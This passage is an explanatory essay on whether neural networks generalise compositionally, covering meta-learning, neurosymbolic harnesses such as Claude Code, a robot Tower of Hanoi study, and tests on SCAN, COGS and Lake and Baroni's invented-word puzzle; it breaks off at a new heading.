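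Critics may also suspect that a network close enough to a symbolic system simply implements one. McCoy and colleagues disagree. They defend what Smolensky called "limitivism", the view that networks approach symbolic systems in the limit but match them only approximately in practice. When they edited the internal vectors of one language model as if they were tensor products, its behaviour changed as predicted in about 90% of cases. They argue that this rate is too high for the symbolic description to be merely convenient, but too low for the model to implement a symbolic system exactly. The other 10% may be partly because the researchers chose roles poorly, so the figure doesn't measure how symbolic the model is.

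### How training can supply a bias

The training examples in Marcus's copying task fitted two rules, and nothing in the network favoured the one that people choose. Meta-learning uses further training to create such a preference.

Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks, each with its own study examples and test examples, instead of on one large set of examples. In each task, the network uses the study examples to make predictions about the test examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error in those predictions. Because the test examples are not among the study examples, reducing this error improves generalisation across the tasks.

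Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with picture categories. In each task, the study examples show a few objects and whether each belongs to the category. The network acquires a bias towards shape, like the child who has learned the word "cup", if sorting by shape gives the right answers on the test examples, and a bias towards colour if sorting by colour does.

The same idea suggests a remedy for the copying failure. A network could practise on thousands of small tasks, each with one column of digits that was always 0 in the study examples but not in the test examples. If the right answer always treated the columns alike, treating them differently would increase the error, which never happened in Marcus's training. If the practice tasks instead followed the rule of subtracting one from odd numbers, the network would learn to prefer that rule.

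There are two main ways to do this. One is to look for good starting weights, so that a few further adjustments are enough for each new task. The other keeps the weights fixed once meta-learning is over and supplies the study examples as part of the input. The network then computes

*y* = f(*x*, *D*),

where *D* is the set of study examples, *x* is the new case and *y* is the answer. With a different *D*, the same weights carry out a different task. Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni used a method of this kind in 2023 to train a small network that combined made-up words much as people do.

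Large language models also learn from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; early", a model will probably continue with "late", although its weights have not changed. Models can acquire this ability without anyone setting up practice tasks, because ordinary text is full of passages that establish a pattern and then continue it, such as glossaries and worked exercises. A network that picks up the pattern will predict the next word better. Russin and colleagues therefore describe training on text as a kind of meta-learning.

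How well a network generalises depends partly on how varied its training is. In an essay called *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen describes an experiment by Raventós and Paul, who trained transformers to work out a linear relationship between numbers from examples in the input. With little variety in training, the network behaved as if the relationships in its training data were the only ones possible. Beyond a certain level of variety, it abruptly became able to handle new relationships. In another experiment, by Felix Hill and colleagues, simulated agents learned a small language either from still images or by acting in a three-dimensional world. The words and the combinations withheld from training were the same, but the agents in the three-dimensional world generalised far better, with 100% accuracy. Lampinen adds that he has seen little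 evidence that such experience improves language models when they are tested on language alone.

Meta-learning weakens the claim that structure must be built in, because a network can learn from experience to prefer a rule. But somebody has to choose the tasks, or find text that happens to contain suitable ones, and the network may acquire only the biases that help with those tasks. The question of generalisation then arises again at the level of tasks, since a network that has learned to generalise within tasks like those it practised may still fail on a different kind of task.

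### How systematic are people?

Griffiths and colleagues also question the standard that the critics apply. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory when people lost track of deeply nested sentences. Some network failures on long inputs may be excusable for the same reason.

The belief that human language is unlimited already depends on excuses of this kind because, as Russin and colleagues explain, it ignores limits on memory, attention and lifespan. Nobody has observed a speaker without those limits. Linguists infer the unlimited ability because a simple rule explains what speakers do within them. Someone studying a network should be able to make the same kind of inference, provided a simple rule explains the network's successes equally well.

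Logical reasoning is a harder case for the critics, because memory doesn't obviously explain the errors. One example is the argument that all whales are mammals because all whales breathe air and all mammals breathe air. The conclusion is true, so it is easy to miss that it doesn't follow from the premises. The fault becomes obvious when "mammals" is replaced with "lizards", though the argument's form is the same. According to Griffiths and colleagues, knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of validity in this way in both people and language models.

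A system that applied rules to symbols purely by their form would treat the two arguments alike. This is a problem for anyone who expects human inference to be systematic throughout. Griffiths and colleagues add that in some rule-learning experiments, people took shortcuts that departed from the symbolic ideal, and networks trained by meta-learning matched the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models did. These findings don't make a network safer to use. People consult a machine about whether an argument is valid partly because their own beliefs mislead them, and a network with the same biases would be a poor check.

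### Fair comparison

Claims that networks are better or worse than people at a task also depend on whether the test makes the same demands on both. In a paper on performance and competence, Firestone proposes several ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring the edges of an image, since human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They can also give people the machine's limits, for example by making them choose from the same fixed list of labels. Sometimes people and machines need different versions of a task, because identical instructions may place very different demands on them.

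Lampinen applied similar reasoning to nested sentences in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024). Earlier work had concluded that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the human training, the models did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

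The prompt may have taught the models the task, but the training may also have taught the people, so an objection to such teaching applies to both or to neither. The models had still read far more text than any person could, so equal instruction does not make their histories equal. It does remove one reason for attributing the models' low scores to a missing ability.

### Whether shared errors show shared competence

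Critics can accept that people make all these mistakes and still deny that a network that makes the same ones explains human thought. Suppose a pupil who knows how to multiply forgets to carry a digit. A network trained on thousands of marked exercise books might predict that exact mistake without being able to multiply. If the pupil checks the working, the answer will probably improve, because the pupil knows a method and can apply it again. The critics want an explanation of that method, and matching the mistakes doesn't provide one.

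Errors are still evidence about the process that produces them. A theory that predicts perfect logic must separately explain why people fail on some arguments and not on others of the same form, whereas a network might explain the successes and failures together. Griffiths and colleagues want future comparisons to cover response times, uncertainty and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy and types of error. Two systems that share an error rate by coincidence are unlikely to match on all of these measures.

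The two sides also disagree about which experiments to trust. Lampinen warns that a researcher who believes in logical rules will tend to design a small logic problem, on which a system of logical rules does well. Most problems people face are less tidy, and a system that has to solve many of them may work quite differently. A researcher replying beneath his essay objects that the people in these experiments bring a lifetime of varied experience. If changing one feature of an artificial picture makes a network stop responding as people do, the network has found a different solution, however well it does on natural images.

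The argument about whales suggests a test that both sides might accept. People who are fooled by the version about mammals can often see the fault once they compare it with the version about lizards, and can then look for the same fault in other arguments. If a network given the same instruction did this too, across many unfamiliar arguments, that would be better evidence that it shares people's competence than if it made as many mistakes as they do.

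## The third position: networks combined with explicit programs

A program that checks logic could also assess the argument about whales and mammals. A neural network would first translate the sentences into a standard form: all W are A, all M are A, therefore all W are M. The program would then look for a case in which both premises hold and the conclusion fails. It would soon find one, in which one A is W but not M and another is M but not W, and it would reach the same verdict if lizards replaced mammals in the argument.

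Supporters of such hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems want networks to recognise patterns and explicit programs to apply rules, search for plans and store facts. But the program can't correct mistakes in what the network gives it. If the network translated the second premise as "everything that breathes air is a mammal", the program would correctly report that the conclusion follows from the premises it received, and the user would get a proof for a bad argument.

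### Marcus's argument

Marcus argued for combining neural networks with explicit programs in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), a reply to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning. In his view, networks are good at learning from data but unreliable at applying abstract rules. His example was Minerva, a language model trained on mathematics, which still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers, something a calculator does without any training.

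He also argues that a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient, and takes his main example from LeCun's own work. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sharing weights across columns fixed the copying network in the same way.

LeCun and Browning had suggested that a network might learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus agrees that this is possible, though he thinks it more likely that something closely related is innate. But he says that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", meaning that a system that uses both a network and symbols is a hybrid regardless of how it came to use them.

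### What a harness contributes

By 2026 this had become an argument about commercial products. A language model only produces text, so developers run it within a harness, ordinary software that manages its input, tools, memory and repeated calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the model might output a request to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

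Anthropic accidentally published the code of this harness, Claude Code, in March 2026. In April, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code was the most important development since the language model, and that it was not a pure language model. He pointed to a central 3,167-line file that matches patterns by explicit rules, as classical symbolic AI did. In a post on X in May, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. Later that month he described the laboratories' use of harnesses as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

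The number of lines of code in a harness is weak evidence for Marcus's case. A word processor also contains a lot of explicit code, but that code doesn't compose the letters people write with it. Harness code supports his case to the extent that it does planning, checking or remembering that the model would do worse on its own.

The counter-claim is that the network writes and directs the programs, so their success is partly the network's. Programmers wrote the rules in older hybrids, whereas in Claude Code the model chooses the tools, writes new programs and decides how to respond to error messages. A November 2026 column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, gives this view some support. It reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model, and that nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, deals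 with security, permissions and automatic checks. The column also mentions ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, on which the best score with one minimal harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, although a different harness also raised one model's score from 63.9% to 99.1%.

The two claims are compatible. Suppose a network writes a program to sort a list of names. The program follows explicit rules, so it will sort a million names as accurately as ten. But the network still has to write the right program. If the user wanted the list sorted by surname and the program sorts by first name, the list will be in the wrong order.

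For someone who relies on the system, it may matter more which part enforces a rule. An Infobae column by someone who builds such systems for companies gives the example of an assistant that handles refunds. The model will sometimes break a written instruction never to refund more than $500, but a limit in the payment software holds whatever the model writes. Similarly, in a 2024 OpenAI test, a model followed a required format 93% of the time with training alone. Adding a program that blocked any other output raised this to 100%. Such a program guarantees that a form's date field contains a date, but not that the date is correct.

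Marcus isn't satisfied with current harnesses either. In the same column he calls the additions "patches" and says the field has to start from scratch. Earlier, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that Claude Code still made plenty of mistakes and that a hybrid design was a starting point, "not a panacea".

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

The good news in that essay was an experiment at Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Both controlled a simulated robot arm playing the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

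The hybrid's planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting position to the goal. Each action has explicit preconditions, such as "nothing is on top of block *x*", and effects, such as "*x* is now on *y*". Because *x* and *y* are variables, the same actions work for three, four or more blocks. The shortest solution for *n* blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks take seven moves and four take fifteen. Small neural networks, each trained for one kind of action, then carry out the plan.

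The hybrid completed 95% of three-block games, compared with 34% for the network alone. On four blocks, which neither had seen in training, the hybrid completed 78% and the network none. Marcus took this as a failure of the network to generalise, as he thought language models had failed in an earlier Apple study of the same puzzle. In Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the senior researcher, Matthias Scheutz, credited rules that reduce trial and error during learning.

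However, planning doesn't seem to have been the networks' main difficulty. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of the network that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time, and it didn't complete a single game. They attribute the networks' failures mainly to the movements themselves, such as repeatedly missing a block when trying to grasp it.

A rough calculation supports them. If a system completes one move with probability *p*, and the moves are independent, it completes *m* moves in a row with probability *p*ᵐ. The table compares this probability with the observed results.

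| Task | Hybrid | Network alone | Network given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move, observed | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, calculated (*p*⁷) | 93% | 38% | 3% |
| Three blocks, observed | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, calculated (*p*¹⁵) | 86% | 12% | under 1% |
| Four blocks, observed | 78% | 0% | 0% |

On three blocks, differences in success on single moves explain almost the whole gap if each move is treated as independent. The moves weren't independent, because the network failed mostly near the start and usually finished the games in which it got past that point, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it would be a mistake to read the gap between 95% and 34% as a measure of planning.

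With four blocks, the network alone completed none of its 50 games, though a 12% success rate would have meant about six. The reason was visible in its opening move. The top block should have gone to the middle platform, but the network put it on the right-hand one, as in the three-block games it had practised. The version with the correct plan made the same mistake, even though its instruction named the middle platform. Critics predict this kind of failure, and the planner avoided it.

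The planner received part of the task's structure, but not the rules of the game. The hybrid inferred those from 50 demonstrations of stacking, while the networks had 300 episodes that included complete three-block games. However, the hybrid's demonstrations came with human labels for the steps and a record of which steps could follow which, and its planning algorithm was an existing, standard one. The hybrid also had a separate detector for the position of each block, and its controllers saw only the blocks that mattered for the current action. The detector and the restricted view have nothing to do with planning, and they probably explain much of the difference in single moves.

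No version changed only the planner, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly how much of the gain came from planning. But Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to write plans from images of the start and goal, and 84% of its plans were optimal while the rest were invalid. If the hybrid's controllers had carried out the valid plans with 95% success, the combination would have completed about 80% of games, much closer to the hybrid's result than to the network's. The researchers also kept a default setting in the network's training software that was meant for a different kind of movement data, but they report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern.

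Other robotics work suggests that the benefit is real but variable. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that adding an explicit plan of simple steps to a vision-language-action model, along with some further training, raised success on a physical arm from 40% to 60%, over 100 trials for each system. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a network extracted a few relevant facts from images of simulated homes for a planner to use, with success rates between 90.3% and 99.5%. A language model can sometimes do the planning too. The system in *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi in multiple trials by reasoning in language, using an explicit, continually updated map of the objects and their relations.

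### Keeping each model call familiar

A planner suits puzzles with fixed rules. Most tasks people give language models have no such rules, so a hybrid for them needs another way to handle unfamiliar tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, propose that a program should split a new task so that each call to the model receives a familiar kind of input, which they call "locally in-distribution".

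In many harnesses, the model's input contains everything that has happened so far. As the task goes on, this record becomes longer and less like anything in the training data, and the model tends to get worse. The alternative they study, a Recursive Language Model, keeps the material outside the model. Suppose the task is to count the complaints in a file of 1,000 customer messages:

1. The harness stores the file as a variable in a Python session. The main model call receives the question and the file's length, but not the file.
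2. The main call writes code to print a few messages and see what they look like.
3. It then writes a loop that divides the file into 20 batches of 50 and sends each batch to a fresh model call, with the instruction to label every message.
4. The program collects the labels and counts the complaints, and the main call reads the total and submits it.

With 8,000 messages the loop runs 160 times instead of 20, but each call still receives at most 50 messages, and the main call can write the same code. This is compositional generalisation, because the program combines familiar pieces to complete a task that is new as a whole.

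To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones, with length measured in tokens. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in its more successful attempts, and applied it only to what the main call wrote.

| Task | Training length | Test length | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 times |
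| GraphWalks | up to 128,000 | 256,000 to 1 million | 2 to 8 times |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 times |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 times |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 times |
| MRCRv2 | 32,000 to 64,000 | 2 to 4 million | 64 times |

For comparison, they trained the bare network on the same short tasks, with the whole text as its input. It often scored higher than the harness on the training tasks but improved less on the long ones. The harness's scores on long tasks rose closely in line with its scores on short ones. Choosing between the two by training score would often have meant picking the one that generalised worse.

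The comparison is somewhat uneven because the longest texts exceeded the bare network's normal input limit, and the researchers had to extend its input window artificially. Part of the harness's advantage is that it never has to process a whole text at once. This helps in practice, but it doesn't mean that the network inside has become better at long texts.

A version of the harness that could run code but not make further model calls helps to show what the code and the model calls each contribute. It generalised well on GraphWalks and MRCRv2, where one short program solves the task at any length. It performed poorly on OOLONG, which requires judging what each piece of text means. For that task, the harness needed both the loop and a network that labelled the pieces accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that the labels were about as accurate in the long tasks as in training.

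These results also bear on whether the network or the explicit program deserves the credit. On eight harder tests, putting Qwen3-30B in the harness without extra training lowered its average score from 22.6 to 15.3, while a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 30.5 to 46.1 in the same harness. If the program were mainly responsible for the performance, it should have helped both models. The stronger model made better use of it, which fits the counter-claim, but that model also gained 15.6 points from software that changed none of its weights.

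### When the split is wrong

Splitting a task protects against errors caused by unfamiliar length, and sometimes by an unfamiliar subject, but only if the task is split correctly. Some tasks can't be split into independent parts. If a clause on page 90 of a contract cancels one on page 3, and no single call to the network includes both pages, each call can return a correct answer to its own question and the combined answer will still be wrong.

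A poor way of dividing the task can also work well in training. Zhang and colleagues trained another harness that learned to read fixed portions of the data, or to write out long intermediate lists by hand. Both shortcuts worked on short texts but failed on long ones, so testing on more short texts would not have exposed them.

Models also don't reliably find a good split on their own. After training on the six short tasks, the weaker model's average on the eight harder tests rose to 22.3, still slightly below its score without any harness, and the stronger model's rose by only 2.4 points. The researchers got a larger gain, from 46.1 to 58.5, when they had a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, work out a suitable strategy for each test and generate practice tasks that required it. Some of the structure therefore came from outside the system, as it did with the Tufts planner.

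The model benefited from the strategy only after practising it. In one experiment the trained model had to solve four tasks in a row, and it completed 55.2% of these sequences. With a hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 47.2%. After practising that method, it completed 77.5%.

The individual pieces may also be unfamiliar to the model. A model call that labels complaints accurately in plain English may fail on sarcasm or on a dialect that was rare in its training data, and the loop will count the wrong labels along with the right ones. Calling the pieces "locally in-distribution" does little to flag this risk, because Zhang and colleagues use the term for any input the model can reasonably be expected to handle, whether or not similar inputs appeared in training. Finding these errors requires checking the model's answers to the pieces against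 known correct answers.

Errors become more likely as the task grows, even when each piece is familiar. If each call is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 calls in the short version of the complaints task will be right about 82% of the time, but all 160 in the long version will be right only about 20% of the time. A count can still be useful with a few wrong labels, but a task in which each step depends on the one before, like moving a tower of blocks, will usually fail after an error unless something detects it and repeats the step.

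## Tests with small artificial languages

To test whether a network can combine familiar parts in a new way, researchers must know which combinations were in its training data. Outsiders can rarely find this out for a large language model, so several groups have trained small networks from scratch on artificial languages. These researchers control every training example, so they can leave out a particular combination and be certain that it is new to the network.

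### SCAN: following simple commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, one of the best known of these languages. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
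| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Each word has the same meaning wherever it occurs. "Opposite left", for example, always means turning left twice before acting. Anyone who has worked out these meanings can carry out every command in the language.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and dominated machine translation when they wrote. They tried 180 versions of different sizes and designs, and split the commands between training and testing in several ways.

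| What was new about the test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 99.8% |
| They needed longer action sequences | 20.8% |
| They combined "turn left" with other words, after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| They combined "jump" with other words, after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random split gave no hint of trouble. One network scored about 93% on it even after training on only 4% of the commands.

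In the length test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands between 24 and 48. The networks might have been stopping too soon, so Lake and Baroni reran the test and prevented them from stopping before they had produced the right number of actions. The best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping early was a large part of its problem, but it still got many of the actions wrong.

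The "jump" test is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The training data included "walk twice", "run twice", "look twice" and many other combinations of those verbs, but "jump" appeared only by itself. The networks couldn't carry out "jump twice", even though "jump" made up about 10% of all training presentations.

The networks did far better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the output of other commands, such as "walk left". In training, they therefore produced LTURN in the middle of longer sequences, but produced JUMP only as a complete answer. Similarly, learning to copy three digits did not help Marcus's copying network with the fourth. Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors with which one network represented different commands, using a measure on which 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. "Run" and "look"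 scored 0.73, but the network did not represent "jump" as similar to "run" or any other command, and the closest scored only 0.15.

A single use of a word may be too little to fairly expect this from, so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32. The network could learn to use the verb, but it needed dozens of examples, whereas someone who knew the rule for "twice" would need none.

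Even when the network succeeded with "turn left", it made some strange errors. In one run it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who got the shorter command wrong would be unlikely to get the longer one right.

In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni (one of SCAN's creators) and colleagues argued that SCAN doesn't always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to. They reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that doing well in one direction didn't guarantee doing well in the other. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a further test with only familiar words, in which networks had to interpret "jump around right" after seeing its parts in other combinations. Recurrent networks failed that test as well. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN,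 but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) reported that a single design could score very differently on different SCAN experiments, which left it unclear which experiment mattered most. For example, scores were 90.3% for one verb and 1.2% for another that follows the same rules.

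### COGS and CFQ: closer to English

SCAN commands cover very little of English grammar. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) tested networks on translating English sentences into logical notation, using types of sentence that make up 70–80% of the sentences in natural text. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an act of smiling by x₁.

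The training data had 21 kinds of gap. In 18 of them, the networks had to interpret a familiar word in a familiar structure where that word hadn't appeared in training. One was the "hedgehog" case mentioned earlier, in which a noun that was only a subject in training becomes an object. In the other three, the structure itself was new. The training data included "Noah ate the cake on the plate", with the longer phrase as the object, but not sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where it is the subject. It also included clauses and phrases nested up to two levels deep, while the test sentences had three to twelve levels.

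Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16–35% across the 21 gaps. They got almost nothing right when the structure was new. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Giving the networks 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped a lot, but only with the gaps that concerned words.

These scores partly reflect how Kim and Linzen marked the answers. An answer had to match theirs exactly, including the numbers in x₁ and x₂, which depend on word positions in the sentence. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the notation strongly affected performance, so a near-zero score doesn't prove that a network can't compute meanings. Kim and Linzen had checked the effect of numbering in the deeply nested sentences and found that wrong numbering alone caused only 0.5% of the errors. In 90.3% of the errors, the network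 had ended its answer too early.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers and colleagues, 2019) took another approach. It introduced CFQ, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries, such as whether the art director of a certain film was somebody's parent. A program generates each question from a set of rules and records which rules it used. Researchers can then choose training and test sets in which each rule is about as common in one set as in the other, but the combinations of rules differ as much as possible.

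This gives a sliding scale of novelty instead of a few hand-picked gaps. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy fell as the combinations differed more, both for three standard network designs and for designs made especially for recombination. Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen this way need not correspond to any principled difference in language. In COGS, by contrast, the tested pairing of word and role never occurs in training.

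### Practising on many languages

In their 2017 paper, Lake and Baroni had suggested that meta-learning might lead networks to extract rules. They tried this in a study published in *Nature*. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a small transformer the same puzzle, in which invented words stand for sequences of coloured circles. The solver sees 14 study examples and then has to interpret 10 new instructions. The supplement to the paper prints one version in full, from which these examples come:

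| Study instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | YELLOW |
| fep | RED |
| blicket | PINK |
| gazzer | GREEN |
| dax wif | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW |
| fep zup dax | RED YELLOW RED |
| blicket kiki fep | RED PINK |
| blicket wif kiki fep | RED PINK PINK PINK |

Four of the words name colours. "Wif" means "three times", "zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Gazzer" corresponds to "jump" in SCAN, since it occurs only by itself in the study examples but appears in every test instruction.

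One of the hardest instructions is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer zup fep" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "dax wif" gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" then swaps the two results, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN. The answer is also longer than any output in the study examples, which have at most four circles.

**What the network practised.** Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 puzzles of this kind, which they call episodes. In a single episode:

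1. A program makes up a grammar, with four colour words and three words that rearrange or repeat. "Dax" might mean red in one episode and "three times" in the next.
2. The program produces study examples and test instructions that follow this grammar.
3. The network receives one test instruction together with all the study examples, as a single string. It does not receive the grammar.
4. It produces a sequence of colours, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring this closer to the target answer.

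Since the words change meaning from one episode to the next, memorising what "dax" means is useless. The network can reduce its error only by getting better at working out meanings from the study examples and combining them. After training, Lake and Baroni fixed the weights and gave the network the puzzle that people had solved, which used a grammar that had not appeared in the training episodes.

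In about 20% of training cases, the target answer was a typical human mistake instead of the correct answer. The researchers wanted the network to reproduce people's errors as well as their successes, and they chose this proportion to match people's error rate.

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. They discarded answers from any stage in which a person had failed to reproduce the study examples within three attempts. The examples stayed on the screen throughout so that memory would not limit the scores.

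The remaining participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of their errors came from treating each word as the name of one circle, including words like "wif". These scores support both sides to some extent. People could usually apply a rule to a word they had met only once, which the recurrent networks had failed to do with "jump". But they got about one answer in five wrong, even though they could look at the examples throughout.

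**How the network compared.**

| Solver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Trained network, best run, answers drawn at random according to its own probabilities | 82.4% |
| Trained network, best run, most probable answer | 100% |
| Trained network, average of ten runs, most probable answer | 92.9% |
| Same kind of network, trained only on the 14 study examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, examples ordered from shortest to longest | 58% |
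| GPT-4, examples in random order | 14% |

The network that scored 0% had essentially the same design, so its score shows how much the practice contributed. Lake and Baroni report in the supplement that the trained network was also over 99% accurate with 26 rules that had not occurred in any training episode, such as one that arranges two colours in a particular pattern of eight.

The network's similarity to people is less remarkable than the first two rows suggest, because the researchers had trained it to make human mistakes at about the human rate. The match was also imperfect, since treating every word as the name of a circle accounted for 56.3% of the network's errors and 24.4% of people's.

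### What practice did not fix

Lake and Baroni then returned to SCAN and COGS. They created practice episodes by shuffling the meanings of the words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another. For comparison, they used a standard transformer without this practice.

| Test | Standard training | With practice episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combinations with "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
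| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles (18 types) | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The 93.92% is far above anything Kim and Linzen found. If their best networks got nothing right on the three types with new structures, an overall score of 35% means they averaged about 41% on the other 18. A likely reason for the difference is that Kim and Linzen ended training once the networks stopped improving on familiar kinds of sentence, while Lake and Baroni trained for much longer. If so, some of what looked like a limit of the design in 2020 came from stopping training too early, and the in-distribution score did not show that further training would help.

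The practice episodes did not help on the remaining tests. The network trained with them got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and on COGS's three types of new structure. Shuffling the meanings of words gives a network practice with new words, but none with longer outputs or new kinds of sentence.

Lake and Baroni acknowledge this limit. They think meta-learning works when a new puzzle as a whole resembles the practice puzzles, even if the particular instructions are new, but that it won't by itself take a standard network further. They add that their network can't produce symbols it has never encountered, that nobody has tested it on the full complexity of natural language, and that children don't learn by solving thousands of made-up grammars. Another experiment, in the supplement, tested people's habit of assuming that a new word has a new meaning. People followed this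 assumption in 68.2% of their answers and relaxed it when the examples contradicted it. The network followed it in 98%, because it had never practised relaxing it.

### New strings in the same grammar

The puzzle had only 10 test instructions, so a perfect score leaves a lot untested. Besides objecting that behaviour alone can't explain systematicity, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on other instructions. They used the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, kept the study examples the same, and generated 100 new test instructions. They tried each one with every possible assignment of words to colours.

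The network was always right on 51 of the strings, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25. Its perfect score on the original 10 instructions was therefore a poor predictor of how it would handle the same grammar in general.

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one failure closely. In the vocabulary of the earlier examples, the network could answer "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", one of the original test instructions, but often failed when a different colour word replaced the first "gazzer". With "dax" there, the answer should be GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The network was right in only 46% of the assignments.

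The original instruction was an easier test than it looks. "Gazzer" is its only colour word, so the correct answer is six green circles, but a solver who forgot to swap the two halves or grouped the words wrongly would give the same answer. Replacing one "gazzer" with "dax" exposes these mistakes, which the network may already have been making on the original instruction.

Some of the failures are debatable. A person might reasonably read the new string as "dax" on both sides of everything that follows "zup", and also accepting this reading raises the network's score to 70%. Some of the other strings could be ambiguous in the same way.

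The effect of colour is harder to excuse. The network got this string right 62% of the time when green was the colour whose word appeared only by itself in the study examples, but only 16% of the time when yellow was. Nothing in the grammar distinguishes the two colours. In correspondence, Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, in case their fixed order had caused the trouble. Their order shouldn't matter either, but shuffling them raised the average from 46% to 64%. Yellow still reached only 41%, while red reached 76%.

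Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed what "wif" meant. During practice, the output of every rearranging or repeating word had contained between two and eight items. The network could learn a word that repeated a colour any number of times from two to eight, though less reliably for the higher numbers, which had been rarer in practice. It could not learn a word that repeated a colour nine times, or one that output the colour just once, leaving it unchanged. The failure at nine resembles the failures on SCAN's longer sequences, since the network had never produced an answer that long. Its failure with a single circle is more telling, because it had often produced one in response to a colour word.

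In a further experiment, they trained new networks on rules of lengths including three and five, but not four. These networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times. A person who understood repetition would have no reason to find four harder than three or five.

The 26 unfamiliar rules each had an output of eight items, a length that had occurred during practice. So the network could learn new arrangements of that length, but it could not extend arrangements it already knew to a length it had not practised.

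Lake and Baroni had already said that their method doesn't extend to forms of generalisation that the network wasn't trained on, and the results for one and nine repetitions confirm this. The 49 strings that the network got wrong at least some of the time are a bigger problem for their claim of human-like systematicity, because those strings use the same words, rules and study examples as the original test.

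However, nobody gave the new strings to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and yellow circles seem unlikely to give anyone particular trouble. But people made mistakes on a fifth of the original instructions, and some of the new strings may be more confusing. Without that comparison, the results show that the network isn't fully systematic, but not how much less systematic it is than a person.

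### Confusing "twice" with "thrice"

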